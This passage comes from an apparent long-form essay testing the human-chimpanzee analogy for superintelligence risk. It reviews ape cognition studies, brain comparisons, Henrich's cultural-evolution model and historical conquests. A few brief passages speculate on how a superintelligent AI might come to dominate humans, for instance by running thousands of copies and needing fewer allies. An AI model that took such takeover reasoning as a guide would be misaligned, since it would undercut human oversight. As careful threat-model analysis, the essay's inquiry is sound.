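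So Chapman's sentence is too strong, but his timing still counts against Version A, the claim that smarter individual minds bring control. Version B, which attributes control to language and accumulated culture, fits the dates better because it predicts a slow start. A defender of Version A could say that foragers had the power to displace apes but no reason to, since they didn't want the forest for plantations or timber. This may be partly true, because a group of people with spears and fire would probably have beaten a group of chimpanzees. But clearing apes out of three countries also took a lot of people and farmland, which foragers didn't have.

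### Do smarter species usually win?

The anonymous forum post calls the human-chimpanzee comparison "pretty compelling" but objects to basing a prediction on a sample of one. It considers other cases where animals of different intelligence live in the same place. Chimpanzees share parts of Africa with lions and leopards, which are presumably less intelligent. The chimpanzees don't reshape the land to suit themselves, and the cats kill them fairly often. The author, who admits to being no expert, knows of no pattern in which the more intelligent animal is safe from the others, wipes out those that threaten it, or controls the local ecosystem.

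Elephants don't rule moths, as AI Impacts noted, and chimpanzees don't rule monkeys. Chimpanzees do hunt monkeys, and at Ngogo in Uganda they have killed so many red colobus that the local population collapsed. But successful predators with smaller brains, such as leopards or wolves, can do the same. Chimpanzees and gorillas also live in the same forest. The Independent's *BWINDI FOREST* reports a census that found 426 chimpanzees in Bwindi, mainly in the north of the park, while gorillas favour the south and the two species overlap in places.

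Humans don't dominate every less intelligent species. Rats and cockroaches do well in cities, and farmers have spent more than a century poisoning insects that keep evolving resistance. People did wipe out smallpox, as the World Health Organization declared in 1980, but that took a vaccine and a worldwide campaign, and most human diseases are still with us. Great apes are much easier to dominate than bacteria because they are few, large, slow to breed and confined to forests that people want. A female chimpanzee may have nine offspring, of which only a third survive infancy. Whether one species is at another's mercy therefore depends on how the weaker one lives as well as on the capability gap. Humans breed slowly too, but there are eight billion of them and they live nearly everywhere.

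One commenter on the forum post gave a theoretical reason why the more intelligent side need not win. People who worry about AI often compare it to a chess player, but the commenter preferred the Hawk-Dove game because in chess one side's gain is the other's loss. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the Hawk-Dove game in 1973 to explain why animals so often hold back in fights. Two animals want something worth V to each of them. A "hawk" fights for it, while a "dove" gives way to a hawk or shares with another dove. If two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C through injury. When C is greater than V, the population settles at a mixture in which a fraction V/C are hawks and the rest are doves, without any of the animals having to reason. The commenter added that "stupid can beat smart" because a player who visibly commits to fighting can force a more rational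 opponent to back down.

This is a fair point against treating every conflict as chess, but the restraint in the model comes from C, the cost of a fight, and disappears when C is small. Two stags can injure each other badly, but a gorilla can't do comparable harm to a logging company, so its readiness to fight doesn't protect it. For AI, the question would be whether humans could still do serious damage to a superintelligence, which can't be determined from a model in which both sides can hurt each other equally.

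### The threshold reply

The forum author thinks the examples suggest that a qualitative difference between humans and other animals lets humans beat other species, while differences among other animals matter little. The author doesn't conclude that the analogy is worthless, because a similar divide might separate humans from a future AI. But the author calls the existence of such a divide "a genuinely open question" and has seen no good reason to be, say, 90 percent confident in it.

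Defenders can accept most of this by treating leopards and monkeys as they treated elephants and moths, and applying the rule only above some level of ability. One commenter put that level at the point where a species can organise groups larger than its members can keep track of personally, a limit often put at about 150 for humans. Another put it at the ability to make better weapons than other animals are born with, but a third replied that shelter and stored food came before weapons. Several thought it was the ability to pass on and build up knowledge.

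The restricted rule still rests on the human example alone, and the commenters couldn't agree on what the threshold is. We also can't infer from one threshold where the next one lies, or whether there is one. One commenter thought there couldn't be a second, because a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, and an AI could only do it faster. If that is right, the AI's advantage would depend on how much speed matters, which we can't learn from chimpanzees.

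Our extinct relatives might enlarge the sample. Around 100,000 years ago several kinds of human were alive, including Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia and the very small people of the Indonesian island of Flores, and only our own is left. This is weak evidence that less intelligent species fare badly against more intelligent ones. The cases aren't independent, since our species spread into all of these regions within a fairly short period, and nobody can test which kind of human was the most intelligent.

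### When both sides are human

Humans have also often taken control of other humans, who have the same kind of brain. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with several hundred soldiers, and two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, seized the ruler of the Inca empire. Historians explain these conquests by steel, horses and guns, by Old World diseases to which Native Americans had no immunity, and by local allies and divisions, none of which requires the Spaniards to have been more intelligent. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and others who resented Aztec rule fought beside Cortés, and the Incas had just been through a civil war.

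These cases count against Version A and for an account based on tools, organisation and luck. They may still be alarming, because they suggest that a fairly small advantage in equipment, together with allies on the other side, can topple an empire. Smallpox also helped the Spaniards, though not through any skill of theirs, and human respiratory infections are now among the biggest dangers to mountain gorillas. An AI wouldn't spread germs by accident, so this advantage doesn't obviously carry over. In tropical Africa disease worked against the invaders, with malaria keeping most European armies near the coast until the nineteenth century. An advantage in weapons can also be temporary. In 1896 an Ethiopian army with modern imported rifles defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. Gorillas could not have done this, however long they had watched people use guns.

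Within a single society, the more able person often works for the less able one. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, but he worked under an army general and an elected government. When the US Atomic Energy Commission took away his security clearance in 1954, his knowledge of physics didn't protect him, because his employers had the law, the budget and the loyalty of other people involved.

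Readers of the magazine The Argument had much the same disagreement in its comments. One wrote that a five-year-old can't trick her parent, but that the child is much smarter than the family's cats and doesn't have the control over them that her parent has over her. The mathematician Terence Tao is smarter than almost everyone and has no such control over other adults. The commenter saw no reason to assume that superintelligence would be like a parent with a toddler, since it might be more like one adult with another. The reply was that people are too alike for such comparisons to show much, which is the objection Grace tried to answer with chess ratings. Someone with an IQ of 130 may plan no better than someone with an IQ of 120, but will almost certainly plan better than someone with an IQ of 80.

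The reply is partly reasonable, but planning better isn't the same as being in charge, and the gap between Tao and the average person isn't small. A better explanation for his lack of power may be that he has only one body and 24 hours in a day, and would need many people's cooperation to run anything. Conquerors needed cooperation too, which is why Cortés's allies mattered so much. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself might need fewer allies, so in that respect neither Tao nor Oppenheimer is a good model for it.

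## Measuring the gap between individual minds

Version A, the claim that smarter minds bring control, holds only if one human is much better than one chimpanzee at individual cognition, meaning what one mind can work out or remember without help from others or from stored knowledge. This is hard to test because an adult who beats a chimpanzee at a puzzle has had decades of conversation and probably some schooling, and it would be unethical to raise a person without them. So researchers have tested children too young to have learned much, or given adults tasks on which knowledge shouldn't help.

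### Children and apes on the same tests

In the largest attempt with children, Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, *Science*, 2007). The chimpanzees averaged ten years old and the orangutans six. None of the participants had seen the tests before, and each took three to five hours to complete them over several days.

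The researchers were comparing two hypotheses. According to the "general intelligence hypothesis", a bigger brain makes humans better at everything, including remembering, learning, perceiving and planning. If so, children should outperform apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. According to the "cultural intelligence hypothesis", which the researchers favoured, humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and most other human abilities come from using those skills. If so, children should do better than apes on social tasks and about as well on the rest.

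Ten of the tasks were about objects. Participants had to remember where the experimenter had put a reward, keep track of it while she moved the cups around, choose the larger of two amounts, tell from a rattle which cup was full, or pull in a reward with a stick. The other six were social and included following someone's gaze, working out what an adult was trying and failing to do, and copying a trick such as shaking a reward out of a tube.

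The percentages of correct responses were as follows:

| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (reading others' goals and gaze) | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Overall, children and chimpanzees both scored 68 percent on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children scored 74 percent and the chimpanzees 36. This is close to what the cultural hypothesis predicts. It is harder to reconcile with Version A, because the children were no better at finding hidden food, even though a child's brain at two and a half is already more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's.

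These averages can depend on a single task, though. Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks, and the causality scores are level only because of the fourth, the stick task. It consisted of a single trial, on which 74 percent of chimpanzees and 23 percent of children succeeded. Without it, the children would lead on causality by about 80 to 63. The social learning scale was also one task, with three trials, but it makes up a third of the social score. Excluding it reduces the children's social lead from 38 points to about 20, which is still large. Guessing also hides differences, especially on the physical tasks. Participants could get a third or half of the answers right by luck on nearly all of those, but on only a third of the social tasks.

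Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge another reading of their results. Since the children were better at the causality tasks that didn't involve handling a tool, the special human ability might be a general grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The human advantage would then again lie in the individual mind, and it would help with engineering as well as conversation.

The children's age is probably the most serious limitation. A ten-year-old chimpanzee is nearly grown up, while a child of two and a half has most of her mental development ahead of her, so equal scores at that age could still be followed by a large gap at twenty. Repeating the experiment on adults wouldn't by itself separate a gap in individual ability from the effects of culture, because adult humans have learned far more from other people. Culture had already influenced even the young children, who had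 been using language for about a year.

Humans also designed and gave the tests, which may have handicapped the apes. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no clear difference whether an ape's partner was a human or another ape. They also measured how readily each participant approached new people and objects. The apes were bolder than the children, and boldness didn't predict social scores.

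This answers the worry that the apes were nervous, but they may still have had trouble reading human signals. Kano (2018) found that chimpanzees looked more at nearby objects after a person signalled an intention to communicate, but unlike human infants and dogs, they didn't use the person's gaze to work out which object the person meant. Dogs also complicate the battery's results, since they do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Herrmann and colleagues treat this as support, because people have bred dogs to live in human cultures. But it also suggests that some of the social tasks measure how well an animal gets on with humans. The children's lead on the social tasks is probably real but somewhat exaggerated.

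### Ayumu and the numerals

In comparisons with human adults, the best-known evidence favours chimpanzees. Working memory holds a few items in mind while someone uses them, as when dialling a phone number. Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007) that young chimpanzees had a better working memory for numerals than human adults. Russell's remark to Kelly that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory, even for digits, seems to be based on this finding.

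Three chimpanzee mothers and their young took part in the study at Kyoto University. One of the mothers, Ai, had learned long before to label sets of objects with numerals. The other five chimpanzees learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen, wherever they appeared. In the final test, a chimpanzee touched a white circle and five numerals came up in random places. After 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, white squares covered the numerals, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. The shortest time is about as long as one eye movement takes, so there is no time to look around the screen. Random guessing would give the right order once in 120 attempts on average.

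Ai's son Ayumu was the best of the young chimpanzees. His accuracy hardly fell as the display time shortened, and he still got about 79 percent right at 210 milliseconds. Nine university students got worse as the time shortened, and he clearly beat them at the two shorter times. People who cite the experiment as evidence about chimpanzees in general tend not to mention that Ai did worse than the students on average. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu's ability to eidetic imagery, an unusually exact visual memory that some human children have and mostly lose as they grow up.

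The comparison is flawed because Ayumu had practised and the students hadn't. He had been working with numerals on a screen since he was four, and in the final test he had ten sessions of 50 trials while each student had one. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched his accuracy after practising.

Cook and Wilson (2010) had two students each do 15,000 trials, at 200 a day, five days a week. The students practised with the numerals on screen for 650 milliseconds, and by the end they were getting 98 and 100 percent right. The skill carried over to 210 milliseconds, where they did much better than the chimpanzee Ayumu. When a pattern then covered the numerals, which makes it harder to rely on the image that lingers in the eye, the students scored 77 and 81.5 percent, about the same as Ayumu.

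The correction spread more slowly than the original claim. The economist Jason Collins published a blog post called *Chimps 1, Humans 0* in 2012, two years after the students' results, and later wrote *Humans 1, Chimps 0* to take it back. *The Chimp Challenge*, an online version of the task, adds a little more evidence, since people did better on it than the 2007 results would suggest.

Ayumu's performance doesn't safely support the common claim that chimpanzees have a better working memory than humans. The later experiments don't prove the opposite, since they involved four people in all, and 15,000 trials may be more practice than Ayumu had. Russell's reply to Kelly needs only some mental task at which chimpanzees are better, but a different task would be a safer example.

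Humans do much better than chimpanzees on other tests of working memory. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed the experiments in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and concluded that a chimpanzee can hold about two items in mind, give or take one, while the traditional figure for a human adult is seven, give or take two. They put chimpanzees level with children of four or five, and think the growth of this capacity may have made complex human technology possible.

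Both numbers are open to argument. Read first based the chimpanzee figure on differences in how well chimpanzees crack nuts with a stone hammer and anvil. For humans, the psychologist Nelson Cowan has argued that the figure is nearer four, because people reach seven with the help of memory tricks. In a foraging test that needed little training, zoo chimpanzees had to remember which containers they had already searched, and some kept track of at least their last four choices. SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* reports that Christoph Völter, one of the researchers, compared the chimpanzees with seven-year-olds. If the chimpanzee figure is two, a human adult holds between two and three and a half times as much. This is one of the few comparisons that gives anything like a numerical answer to how much smarter humans are, and it covers only one ability.

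### Brains: mass, neurons and wiring

We can weigh brains without giving anyone a test, which might seem to avoid the problem. Herrmann and colleagues put the human brain at roughly three times the size of a great ape's, while some writers on AI say four. Typical figures are about 1,350 grams for a human and a little under 400 for a chimpanzee, a ratio of about three and a half, so the two estimates differ mostly because of rounding.

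The number of neurons, the cells that do most of the signalling, may be a better guide than brain weight. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count them by turning brain tissue into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. By this method, the human cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that matters most for reasoning and planning, has about 16 billion neurons. Estimates are around nine billion for gorillas and six or seven billion for chimpanzees. Humans therefore have about two and a half times as many as chimpanzees and less than twice as many as gorillas, a smaller lead than by weight. The difference also looks like one of degree, since a human brain has about as many neurons as expected in a primate brain of its size.

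Neither brain weight nor neuron count alone is a reliable guide to a species' abilities. An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, but nearly all of its neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and its cortex has fewer than a chimpanzee's. Counting only cortical neurons would therefore rank elephants below humans. But long-finned pilot whales, which people in the Faroe Islands still hunt, seem to have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice the human number.

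Animals with small brains can also do surprisingly well. Other researchers have given Herrmann and colleagues' test battery to monkeys, lemurs and parrots. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt and colleagues, 2012) found that baboons and macaques scored broadly the same as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reported that ravens did well too, though a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams. Either brain size matters less than people suppose, or the battery is too easy to show the benefits of a larger brain. If the battery is too easy, that would weaken the finding that children and chimpanzees are equal on physical tasks, because a test on which monkeys keep up with apes might also miss a real difference between apes and humans.

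People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests, but the correlation is only about 0.2 to 0.3, so brain size accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. It could matter more between species, where the differences in size are much larger.

Wiring may matter more. Brain scans can trace the bundles of fibres that connect distant regions. In 2019, researchers in Amsterdam found stronger links in humans than in chimpanzees between the areas that combine information from several senses. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle that joins regions people use for language, also reaches much further into the side of the brain in humans. Early scans suggested that chimpanzees almost lacked this extension, but in 2025 researchers at a Max Planck institute in Leipzig reported a weaker version in chimpanzees.

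Scans of adults can't show whether these connections make an individual human smarter before any learning takes place, because they can't separate what people are born with from what they learn. The people scanned have usually been talking for decades and reading for most of that time, and adults who learn to read show changes in the arcuate fasciculus itself. We also can't tell from a thicker bundle of fibres how much better an individual can plan.

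### Whether apes have one intelligence or several

All these comparisons give "the chimpanzee" a single score, but individual apes differ from one another in lasting ways. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) gave 43 apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) the same tests every two weeks for a year and a half. After correcting for measurement error, they found that more than three quarters of the differences came from stable traits and the rest from an animal's state on the day.

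In a follow-up, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (*Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, 2026) gave six tasks to 48 apes of the same four species, ten times over a year and a half. The species overlapped heavily. The Brighter Side of News' *Great apes show mental differences that do not follow human rules* reports that every task had strong and weak performers from each species, and that two groups of chimpanzees differed substantially. Apes that had taken part in more research did better on several tasks, and where upbringing made a difference, apes raised by their own mothers did better. No humans took part, so the study shows overlap only among apes. Still, these results should make us wary of concluding much from the average of one group of chimpanzees, including the sanctuary chimpanzees who matched the German children.

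The researchers also looked at whether an ape that is good at one task tends to be good at others. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do somewhat better on others, and psychologists summarise this as a general factor, or "g". The apes showed this pattern only in part. Their scores on non-social tasks, such as reasoning about quantities, were correlated, but an ape that was good at following a gaze was no more likely to be good at understanding other social cues, or at anything else. Earlier work on the battery had hinted at this. According to *A Modular Mind?*, Herrmann's team found no single factor that could account for the differences among their chimpanzees.

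If that is right, "how much smarter is a human than a chimpanzee?" may not have one answer, because chimpanzees may have no single quantity to compare. Ngo's suggestion that a single scale of intelligence is a good first approximation would then fit humans better than apes. The evidence is weak, though. Some of the tasks measured abilities poorly, and one, on reasoning about probabilities, was too unreliable to use for comparing individuals. Scores for two badly measured abilities may not correlate even if the abilities do. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Bohn stressed that the sample was small and said that nobody has yet built tests specifically for assessing ape cognition.

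### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Tests designed around what chimpanzees care about, which is mostly food, can turn up abilities that people had assumed were human. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, studied how chimpanzees respond to conflicting evidence. Esther Herrmann and Josep Call, who had led the work on the battery, were among the researchers, and the chimpanzees lived at Ngamba Island in Uganda, one of the two sanctuaries it had drawn on. Between 15 and 23 chimpanzees took part in each of five experiments, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?*

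An experimenter hid food in one of two boxes and gave the chimpanzee either a strong clue, such as a view of the food through a window, or a weak one, such as a rattle when she shook the box. The chimpanzee chose a box. Then she gave a clue in favour of the other box and let the chimpanzee choose again. Chimpanzees that started with a weak clue usually switched when a strong one contradicted it, while those that started with a strong clue mostly kept their first choice.

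An animal could do this by a crude rule, such as choosing the most vivid clue, so the later experiments were harder. A clue that only repeated an earlier one had less effect than a new one. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes the test that surprised the researchers most. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box, and the experimenter then pulled out a stone. The rattle was no longer a reason to expect food, and the chimpanzees switched to the other box.

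Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent pieces of evidence and weigh them against one another. This is an ambitious conclusion, because an animal can respond sensibly to evidence without thinking about it, as an amoeba does when it follows a chemical towards food. The stone experiment is the best evidence for it, since an animal that simply went for rattling boxes would have stayed with the first one. Space Daily's *Chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary were shown evidence* (2026) reports that people have compared the ability with that of four-year-old children, and that Schleihauf considers the difference between chimpanzees and humans here one of degree. She adds that humans, unlike chimpanzees, ask one another for reasons and give them.

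This matters quite a lot for Version A, because if chimpanzees can weigh evidence, that ability isn't what put humans in charge. A defender can reply that humans weigh much longer chains of evidence about things they can't see, which is surely true of adults. But people who do this nearly always have words or writing to help them, and the experiments can't take that help away.

### Language and algebra

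A ratio makes no sense for abilities that no ape has mastered to any degree, because the ape's score is zero. Herrmann and colleagues mention language, symbolic mathematics and scientific reasoning. Apes raised and trained by people have learned to use many signs or symbols, but none has acquired a language with full grammar, in which a speaker can put one clause inside another or say what would have happened if it had rained.

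Part of the difficulty may lie in how apes learn symbols. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009), a review of the work with numerals, reports that chimpanzees have some grasp of both how many things a numeral stands for and where it comes in the sequence. But they were worse than humans at a range of other tasks, including imitation and a skill called symmetry. A child who has learned to pick the word "red" when she sees the colour can normally pick the colour when she sees the word, while chimpanzees often have to learn the second step separately. Algebra requires much more than this, since a letter has to stand for a number not yet worked out.

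Algebra is a doubtful measure of individual cognition, however. Babylonian scribes were solving what we now call quadratic equations nearly 4,000 years ago, but mathematicians began to use letters systematically for known and unknown quantities only in the 1590s. No single person made all the advances in between, and most humans who have ever lived couldn't have solved for x. Still, an ordinary child from any society can learn some algebra from a teacher, and no chimpanzee can. This is a difference between individual minds, but it lies more in what they can learn than in what they can invent.

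Grammar is a better case for Version A, because children seem able to create some of it themselves. Until the late 1970s most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and no common sign language. When new schools in Managua brought deaf children together, the teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, but the children began to sign among themselves. Younger children who arrived later made the signing more regular and complex, and linguists now recognise the result as a full language. Chimpanzees also live in groups but have never developed anything like it. But no Nicaraguan child created the language alone. A deaf child who grows up with hearing relatives and no sign language usually invents gestures and puts them in a fairly consistent order, but they stay much simpler than the language that developed in the schools.

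## Testing what accumulated culture contributes

The widest gap between children and apes in Herrmann's tests was in copying a trick from an adult. Several anthropologists think this ability did more than reasoning to put humans in charge, because people who copy well can start from what earlier people worked out. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, grant that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but argue that none of us is nearly clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. They credit social learning (acquiring skills and beliefs from others) and the cumulative culture it makes possible.

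Boyd and colleagues' main example is the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic. The best winter parkas needed skins from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Women made boots waterproof with a double stitch, using bone needles that left holes narrower than the thread. Families got light and heat from soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. The only wood was driftwood, so hunters strengthened their short bows with woven sinew. Boyd and colleagues doubt that readers could work all this out on their own.

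Henrich made the argument at book length in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He imagines dropping 50 office colleagues and 50 capuchins, small monkeys from Central and South America, into an African forest without equipment, and he expects more of the monkeys to survive two years. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review sympathetic to his general view, summarise his thesis as the claim that humans live in so many habitats, and dominate most of the animals there, because of technology and social organisation built up over generations, not because of individual "smartness". This is Version B, but it gives culture much of the credit that Version B gives brains.

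### Burke and Wills

Explorers have accidentally run something like Henrich's experiment. In August 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke, a police officer, led an expedition out of Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. Burke, Charles Gray, John King and the surveyor William John Wills nearly reached the north coast in February 1861. Gray died on the way back. The other three reached their depot at Cooper Creek, in the dry interior, on the evening of 21 April, and found that the men they had left there had gone that morning.

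The Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, gave the explorers fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern with hard spore cases that people grind into flour. Burke distrusted them and fired a shot to scare off a man who had taken some cloth. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves and ate a great deal of it, but Wills wrote in his journal that he was getting weaker although his appetite was good. He and Burke died around the end of June. King went to the Yandruwandha, who took him in, and a search party found him alive in September.

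Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and people who don't get enough of that vitamin waste away and lose strength in their legs. Scientists have suggested that the Yandruwandha removed most of the danger through their preparation, which included roasting the plant and mixing the flour with plenty of water, and that the explorers left out part of the process. The explorers could hardly have discovered their mistake by experiment, since the food filled their stomachs and the harm came weeks later. Richerson and Boyd, in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, repeat a similar example from Henrich. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which people remove by long soaking and toasting. Amounts too small to taste do serious damage over the years, so a clever cook who skips a step to save work will think she has improved the recipe.

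A defender of Version A could fairly object that Burke's men were exhausted before they began to live off the land, and then had about ten weeks to learn how. The main case that Boyd and colleagues use partly meets this objection. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. His men had food for three years and a large library. All 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where, according to Boyd in *Culture*, Inuit had raised their children for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived. But Amundsen had only a handful of men, and even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed Franklin's 129.

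The explorers and the people around them had the same kind of brain, so these cases are good evidence that a human brain without local knowledge is not enough. They don't show how much the brain contributes. It does matter, since a chimpanzee could not have learned what the Netsilik knew by going to them for instruction.

### How copying can add anything

Boyd and colleagues use a simple model to explain why copying might not make a population more capable. Copying saves people the trouble of finding things out, so copiers do well while they are rare. As they multiply, more of them copy other copiers, and what they pick up may be out of date or suited to some other place. Copiers spread until they do no better than people who learn for themselves, and by then the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

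Copying helps the population only if it also leads to better skills. This can happen if people copy only when a problem is too hard to solve themselves, if they copy whoever is most successful, or if they make small improvements to an existing tool and the next generation starts from the improved version.

The kayak keel seems to have developed this way. In the 1820s hunters in West Greenland had guns but couldn't use them afloat, because a kayak veered off course while they picked up a gun and aimed. Jens Reimer, a prominent hunter, fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. It was noisy and the fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but they made poor versions and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates happened to keep their kayaks steady enough to shoot from, and over the next 50 years hunters developed them into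 the modern keel. Nobody had planned this result, but Reimer was trying to reason his way to a solution, so individual thought played some part.

Skills that people learn from one another can also disappear when the people who have them die. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Afterwards the community had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). People remembered these things but couldn't make them, and for about 40 years their numbers fell. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and the population grew.

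### Henrich's model of skill loss in Tasmania

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, tried to explain a much longer decline. People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge joined it to Australia, and rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had almost all of these and hundreds more. Archaeologists have found Tasmanian bone tools at least 18,000 years old, but these became rarer from about 8,000 years ago and had vanished by about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from the record at around the same time. (Some of them may have come from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians perhaps never fished at all.)

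Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so his explanation rests on numbers. Let N be the number of people who learn a skill and can learn it from one another. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner ends up worse than that person by an amount α, the copying loss. Learners' results also vary, and β measures how widely they spread, so a few learners surpass their teacher through luck or a useful experiment. In each generation, average skill then changes by

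−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N.

In a larger group the best person is likely to be further above the average, and in this model the distance is β ln N. Learners who copy that person fall short of them by α − 0.577β on average. The 0.577β correction arises because the curve Henrich uses for learners' results has a longer tail on the good side. The skill improves from one generation to the next if the gain of β ln N is bigger than this loss, and decays if it is smaller.

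Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners needed to keep a skill, which is e raised to the power (α/β − 0.577). This is about 616 learners if α/β is 7 and about 4,550 if it is 9. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the number by about 2.7, so a skill that is only somewhat harder to copy needs a much larger population. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of contact. He left out children and older people, allowed for men and women doing different work, and arrived at about 800 learners for a typical skill. The table gives the change per generation, in units of β, for that number and for an imaginary network of 10,000.

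| α/β | Learners needed | Change with 800 learners | Change with 10,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +0.26 | +2.79 |
| 8 | 1,674 | −0.74 | +1.79 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.74 | +0.79 |

While Tasmania was joined to the mainland, its people may have belonged to a network large enough for even hard skills to improve. After rising seas cut them off, the harder skills would have decayed until people gave them up for easier ones, such as making a one-piece spear instead of a barbed one, while the easiest skills kept improving. Henrich thinks this matches the archaeology, because Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools were disappearing.

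Nobody had measured α or β for any of these tools, so the ratios 7 and 9 are only illustrations, and it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever people lost must have been hard to copy. Henrich's comparison with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the formula. The climate there is similar or harsher and the foods were much the same, but the people had bows, seal nets, barbed fishing spears and sewn bark canoes. They had also kept in touch with larger groups to the north. This makes it hard to believe that Tasmanians did without such tools because they had no use for them on a cold, wet coast.

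### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its application to Tasmania. They point out that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up, while Henrich's list also includes things they may never have had. Making a bone point is fairly easy, since it mostly means breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and mined ochre, which are harder. If isolation caused people to lose the hardest skills first, Tasmanians should have stopped doing these things before they stopped making bone points.

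Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that everyone copies the most skilled person. Children in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations where people copy only their parents, or only the majority, larger populations are no more skilled than smaller ones. The effect of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. Henrich in effect calls a skill complex if it is hard to copy. The economist Herbert Simon defined complexity by how much the parts of a thing depend on one another, and Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less under his definition.

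Their last objection is that the predicted link between population size and toolkit complexity rarely appears in the record. They count eight studies that compare population size with at least one other possible cause of complex tools. Two of these found that larger populations had more complex toolkits. The first covered 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania. The second, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), covered 40 farming and herding groups on several continents and was led by Mark Collard, one of the critics. The other six found no such link, and in four of them complexity was associated only with environmental risk. Most of the negative results come from hunter-gatherers, which is a problem for the model because those are the societies it was built to explain.

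Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later in 2016, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that Henrich's original paper had already covered learning from parents. If people copy the most skilled person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p. Skills then change more slowly, but the number of learners needed stays the same. The effect disappears only if p is zero, in which case skills never improve. The reply also cites evidence that the Aka, foragers in Central Africa, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans as well as from their parents.

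They respond to the six negative studies by arguing that the relevant number is how many people share information. A census of one group can miss most of these people if its members often visit and learn from their neighbours. They left Tasmania for a separate paper.

The reply about parents seems right. The reply about the census is a correct reading of the model, but it makes the model harder to test. Unless someone measures who learns from whom, a defender can explain any small group with complex tools by supposing it had many contacts.

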